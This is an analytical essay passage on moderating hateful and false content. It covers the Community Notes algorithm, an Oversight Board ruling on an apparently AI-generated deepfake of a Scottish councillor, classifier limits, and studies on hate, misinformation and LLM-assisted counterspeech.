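Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, tries to avoid having one group make these judgements. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm then looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its basic model predicts each rating as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a general average, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note suits the rater's point of view, which the algorithm infers from past ratings without asking about their politics. The term *i*ₙ is the note's appeal after allowing for the rater's generosity and viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone only if its *i*ₙ is at least about 0.40.

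In this invented example, nine in ten raters have a viewpoint of −1, the rest have a viewpoint of +1, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for all of them.

| | Rating from the −1 side | Rating from the +1 side | Average of all ratings | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that one side likes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Note that both sides like | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

A simple average would favour the first note because its supporters outnumber its opponents, but the algorithm selects the second. This makes it harder for a large faction to push its own notes through, but agreement between the sides doesn't guarantee that a note is true. They can approve a false note if they share the same mistake, and an accurate note may never appear if one side hates it.

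In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes too, which are labelled as AI-written. People still do the rating. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of the Community Notes team, defend this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They expect AI to provide notes faster and for more posts, and they propose training the AI writers on the ratings. They also warn that AI could produce more notes than people have time to rate. Training on ratings is also risky because raters judge whether a note is helpful, so a polished note with a wrong figure could pass if nobody opens its sources.

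## A fake video judged as hate speech and as misinformation

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. In it, she appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. She never said it, and the video seems to be AI-generated. On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take it down. The Board judged the video under Meta's rules on hate and misinformation, and reached a different conclusion under each.

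### The album and the complaints

The video was part of an album. The Oversight Board's announcement of the case, *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), describes the rest. A second video shows a protester praising the anti-fascist movement Antifa in seemingly AI-generated audio. An apparently real photograph shows several women, including the councillor, at a protest against the far right, and gives their names. The caption accuses the councillor of tax evasion without giving evidence.

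During anti-immigration protests across the United Kingdom in 2025 and 2026, some protesters claimed that housing asylum seekers in hotels endangered women. The councillor had publicly rejected such claims as racist disinformation, so the fake video shows her accepting an accusation she disputes.

The album and video got more than 5,000 views. Two people, one of them the councillor, reported the video for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not send the video to a human reviewer, either then or when both people appealed. The other person took the case to the Board. Once the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label.

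### Three rules, several answers

| Meta's rule | Meta | Majority of the Board | Minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | Leave it up | Remove it | It is not hate speech |
| Misinformation | Leave it up, with no label | Don't remove it, but add a "High Risk AI" label | Add only a milder "AI Info" label, or remove it |
| Bullying and harassment | Leave it up | Leave it up | None reported |

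The dispute over hate speech was mostly about how many refugees the sentence accuses. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) says the company read it as a claim about some refugees, not a generalisation that equates all or most of them with criminals. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the majority thought the video accuses refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought it attacked the politician's supposed opinions, not refugees, and added that platforms should apply a higher threshold before removing political speech.

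The fake sentence contains neither "all" nor "some". A similar sentence would be "Children are welcome in this restaurant even if they throw food, because adults do that too." Nobody would take this to mean that every child throws food, and the comparison with adults works even if only a few adults do. This supports Meta's reading. But "even if" presents throwing food as the obvious objection to letting children in, which makes sense only if people regard it as typical of children. The fake sentence likewise presents rape as the obvious objection to welcoming refugees, which supports the majority's reading.

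The minority are probably right that the joke targets the councillor. But it works only if the viewer associates refugees with rape, so it is hard to mock her this way without also accusing refugees.

The dispute under the misinformation rule was about what to do with a fake, since nobody seems to have argued that the councillor really said these words. Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. None of the outside organisations in Meta's Trusted Partner programme had flagged the video as false and dangerous, and no third-party fact-checker had reviewed it.

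Meta reserves the stronger label for content with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. It said this video carried no such risk because there was no election or crisis at the time, few people had engaged with it, and it seemed to be meant as comedy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), the majority found the points about timing and reach unconvincing. The point about comedy is not much better, because viewers have to know the video is fake to get the joke, and a label is the simplest way to tell them.

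One minority considered the video familiar political satire and wanted Meta to apply only the milder label, without reducing the video's reach. Another minority wanted Meta to remove it as misinformation, arguing that the harm was grave and that Meta applies few AI labels in practice. This second argument is partly about Meta's record, so someone who trusted Meta to label such videos reliably might accept the majority's answer instead.

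Meta's bullying rule protects private individuals from unwanted manipulated images of themselves, but not adult public figures such as an elected councillor. On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that mocked a young Muslim woman for taking part in a menstrual health campaign. The video showed her exercising absurdly and eating junk food, and the Board found that it broke the bullying rule.

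Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and that Meta had 60 days to respond. The recommendations are not binding, unlike the orders to remove the videos. In the councillor's case, the majority wanted Meta to use "high risk" labels in more situations, do more to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, penalise accounts that repeatedly share it, and publish data on when it applies labels. These changes could help with the next fake video, but they won't help a moderator decide whether an implied accusation covers some refugees or all of them.

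### The transcript and the hostility classifier

Suppose a platform ran a hostility classifier on a transcript of the councillor's video. The transcript contains no slur, insult or threat, and its main clause is a welcome. The accusation is in the rest of the sentence, particularly in the word "too", which presupposes that refugees commit rape. Many classifiers miss this kind of implicit hate.

A classifier might flag the sentence anyway, because "refugees" and "rape" probably appear together in many hateful posts. That would match the majority's ruling, but for a poor reason. One could check for this by testing the classifier on "Refugees are welcome here, even if people falsely call them rapists," which uses similar words but rejects the accusation. If the classifier flagged both sentences, it would make the same sort of mistake Perspective made with "No Muslim deserves to die."

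The transcript also doesn't show who is responsible for the words. They would be the same whether the councillor said them, a stranger invented them, or a newspaper quoted them in a report on the case. The Board's ruling quotes the line in full, so a platform that deleted every text in which this sentence scored high would also delete the ruling.

Besides the transcript, a language model's prompt could include Meta's policy, a description of the album, and a note that the video appears to be synthetic. Today's models would probably recognise the implication, but they would still have to decide whether it covers refugees as a group. The Board's members disagreed about that after almost four months with the case. If a developer used the ruling as a training example, its gold label would be "hateful" and would omit the minority's view, just as the gold labels in HateXplain omit the views of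 outvoted annotators.

### Six claims for a fact-checker

A fact-checking system would first have to find the claims. The album contains or implies at least six.

| Claim | Evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The councillor said these words | The sound doesn't quite match her face, and she says they contradict everything she stands for | Refuted |
| Some refugees have committed rape | Convictions, which exist for any group of millions of people | Supported |
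| Refugees in general are rapists | Crime statistics | Refuted |
| The councillor evaded tax | None in the album | Not enough evidence, unless a search finds some |
| The protester praised Antifa | The audio seems to be AI-generated | Refuted or not enough evidence |
| The women protested against the far right | The photograph appears to be real | Supported |

The first claim is about what one person said, and the next two are about refugees. If someone found a genuine recording of the councillor saying the words, the first verdict would change to "supported" and the AI label would no longer be appropriate. The recording would not affect whether the implication about refugees is true, and the majority's stated reason for calling it hateful would still apply.

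An AI label would warn viewers that the councillor may not have said the words, but they could still come away thinking the video had a point about refugees. A label is also weaker than a verdict, because AI-generated doesn't mean false. If someone cloned the councillor's voice to dub one of her real speeches into Gaelic, the result would be AI-generated but could be accurate.

Whether a fact-checker should test the second claim or the third depends on the question that divided Meta and the majority. Under Meta's interpretation, the implied claim is true and the video isn't hateful, while under the majority's, the claim is false and the video is hateful. The interpretation that makes the claim false also makes the video hateful here because both judgements depend on the meaning of the same sentence. In other cases, a true statement about some members of a group can still be part of an attack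 on all of them, as with the tourists' litter fines.

### How often hate and falsehood occur together

Several studies have looked for a connection between hateful speech and false claims, with mixed results. If hateful posts were nearly always false, a platform could send whatever its hostility classifier flagged to its fact-checkers, and perhaps use a claim's tone to help judge whether it is true.

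Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024) found an association between misinformation and harmful language on Twitter. According to the summary of their results in *Toxic Synergy Between Hate Speech and Fake News Exposure* (Kim, Elmas and Menczer, 2024), false headlines were more likely than true ones to contain harmful language. Posts that linked to low-quality news sites also contained more of it, as did the other posts of people who shared such links.

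However, the connection was weak. A 2025 replication, *Investigating the Hate–Credibility Nexus Across Datasets and Content Formats*, reports that the original analysis explained 0.7% of the variance. The replication used newer tools that take context into account when scoring hate, and explained 4.4%.

Both figures are small, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half of a set of headlines are false and half are hateful, and someone guesses that every hateful headline is false and every other one is true. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. If hate explains 0.7% of the variance in falsehood, the correlation is √0.007, or about 0.08, and the guesses will be right about 54% of the time. At 4.4%, the correlation is about 0.21 and the guesses will be right about 60% of the time.

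The replication then applied its method to WELFake, a dataset of real and fake news, and got the opposite result. Real news contained *more* hate, in both short and long texts. It was also more direct, while the low-credibility texts mainly used reported speech. "The newcomers are animals" would be direct, and "Residents say the newcomers are animals" would be reported.

The replication suggests that publishers of false news use reported speech so that they can deny responsibility for the hate. The maker of the councillor's video similarly attributed the accusation to somebody else. But honest journalists also quote hateful remarks, so quotation alone doesn't reveal a motive. It is safest to conclude that the connection depends on which true and false texts researchers collect, so a platform couldn't assume that a pattern from one collection would hold for its own users.

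Kim and colleagues studied the news that hateful users might see. They took tweets that annotators had already labelled and sampled 630 users who had written at least one hateful tweet about Jews, Muslims, Black people, Latinos or Asians. For comparison, they sampled 630 others who had mentioned these groups in tweets that were not hateful. They collected 104 million posts from the accounts that these users followed, covering the 100 days before each user's tweet. They counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to a news site with a trust score below 60 out of 100 from the ratings company NewsGuard.

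Among posts linking to rated news sites from accounts the typical hateful user followed, 7.3% were low-credibility, compared with 4.0% for the typical user in the other group. The number of low-credibility posts did not differ significantly between the groups. The percentage was higher for hateful users because the accounts they followed posted fewer links to credible news. For example, 40 unreliable links out of 1,000 would be 4.0%, while 40 out of 550 would be 7.3%.

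The difference in shares was significant only for users who had attacked Jews or Muslims, and 444 of the 630 hateful users had attacked Jews. The difference also came from posts that hardly anyone had liked or retweeted, which fact-checkers are less likely to examine. Users who had written antisemitic tweets were exposed to a higher share of low-credibility news from left-leaning sources, especially far-left ones, while for users who had attacked Muslims the increase came from right-leaning sources.

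Kim and colleagues don't claim that false news made anybody hateful. It may reinforce prejudice, but prejudiced people may also choose to follow accounts that share it. They also measure exposure only indirectly, because people don't see every post from the accounts they follow, and unreliable sites sometimes publish accurate stories.

### What eleven groups can show

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked whether the groups that spread misleading claims are also the toxic ones. They searched 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023, for accounts that kept retweeting the same people or posting very similar text. They found 11 probably coordinated groups, with 541 accounts in total.

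GPT-5.2 then checked the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted and labeled 12 misleading. One researcher confirmed each one against outside fact-checks. The researchers describe no similar check of the other 179, so the model may have missed some misleading posts. All 12 came from three of the groups. To measure toxicity, the researchers compared the average Perspective scores of each group's members with those of ordinary users.

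The correlation between a group's toxicity and its number of misleading posts was 0.32, which was not significant. (The numbers in their summary table give about 0.23.) Elmas and colleagues conclude that the two are uncorrelated, but 11 groups are too few to show that. A standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation *r* from *n* cases first converts it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)) = ½ ln(1.32 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 0.33

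with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3) = 1 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.35. The 95% range for *z* is therefore about −0.36 to 1.02, which converts back to a correlation between −0.35 and 0.77. The true relationship could be moderately negative, absent or strongly positive. For a correlation of 0.32 to be significant, the study would have needed about 38 groups. Even this calculation is rough, because eight of the 11 groups had no misleading posts at all.

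Two of the groups are more informative than the correlation. One consisted of eight accounts that almost exclusively retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation. Five of the posts they spread alleged that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza, but the clip they used came from a 2013 student protest in Egypt. A randomly chosen member of this group would have a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen ordinary user only about 37% of the time.

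The other group mainly retweeted accounts affiliated with the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir. It was the most toxic of the 11, and its members would be the more toxic in the same comparison about 73% of the time. Yet none of its widely retweeted posts was among the 12 misleading ones. A platform that searched for misleading claims by looking for toxic accounts would have investigated this group and overlooked the first.

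These examples also warrant caution. The first group's posts were mostly in Hindi, in which Perspective has missed obvious abuse. The dataset also excluded tweets with racist or derogatory keywords, which removed some of the hate that might have accompanied false claims.

Elmas and colleagues also simulated removing accounts. Removing the nine accounts that had most often retweeted the 12 misleading posts eliminated all coordinated retweets for five of them. Removing up to 30 of the accounts most active in spreading all 191 posts did not eliminate all coordinated retweets for any of the 12. The first method works only if somebody has already identified the misleading posts, so neither toxicity nor activity was a good substitute for checking the claims.

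### Replying to a post that is both hateful and false

People can answer a post instead of removing it, which researchers call counterspeech. Fact-checkers and anti-hate charities practise it differently. A fact-checker might reply to the councillor's video, "This video is fake, and she never said this." That reply leaves the accusation against refugees unanswered. Someone from a charity might object to blaming a whole group for the crimes of a few, but readers could still believe the video was real.

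Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, tested whether one reply can both counter hate speech and correct misinformation. They wrote 213 short hateful messages based on claims that fact-checkers had investigated, and kept the 108 for which they found charity material answering a similar stereotype. The messages are about Muslims, Jews, migrants, women, disabled people and LGBTQIA+ people. One example is the complaint that Canada wants to make it illegal to protest against "LGBTQ stuff". The bill it refers to would have let Ontario's attorney general temporarily ban acts of intimidation within 100 metres of certain properties. The complaint also draws on the stereotype that gay and transgender people demand special rights.

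GPT-4o mini wrote three replies to each of the 108 messages, 324 in all.

- For the fact-checkers' version, it received a fact-checking article and instructions to give verifiable facts in neutral, unemotional language.
- For the charities' version, it received material that answers a stereotype, with instructions to be kind, challenge the stereotype, and acknowledge any fears behind the message.
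- For the mixed version, it received both kinds of material and instructions to correct the facts *and* answer the stereotype, politely and with support for the group.

Eleven fact-checkers and 12 charity workers then edited the replies, leaving about 40% unchanged. The charity workers changed 73% of the replies written in the style of charities, while the fact-checkers changed 45% of those written in the style of fact-checkers. Both groups often removed stock phrases. The model had overused "claim" and "false" when imitating fact-checkers, and "it's important to recognize" when imitating charities. Six volunteers separately compared heavily edited replies with the originals, and preferred the edited version 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the question.

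Finally, 37 people recruited online rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view, on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good". The table gives the average ratings.

| How well the reply... | Fact-checkers' version | Charities' version | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the false claim | 3.37 | 2.43 | 3.46 |
| Challenges the stereotype | 2.57 | 2.94 | 3.22 |
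| Promotes empathy for the group | 1.96 | 2.96 | 2.91 |
| Discourages others from agreeing | 2.88 | 2.71 | 3.13 |

Each specialised version did well at its own task and poorly at the other. The mixed version roughly matched the better of them on facts and on empathy, and had the highest average on stereotypes. It was also significantly better than the charities' version at discouraging agreement. The paper concludes that the mixed version beat the fact-checkers' version on this measure, but the reported test compares it only with the charities' version, which scored lowest.

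A reply can therefore correct the facts and still be kind. The ratings are less reliable than their neat pattern suggests, because raters who saw the same replies had a kappa of only 0.25. Combining the two kinds of reply may also make them harder to read. Even after editing, the mixed replies had a reading level of about 17 years of schooling, which is slightly higher than the others and high for something people read while scrolling through Facebook.

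The researchers wrote the hateful messages themselves, and the raters judged how good each reply was at discouraging agreement, not whether it changed their own minds. The people who post such messages took no part, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three versions would persuade them.
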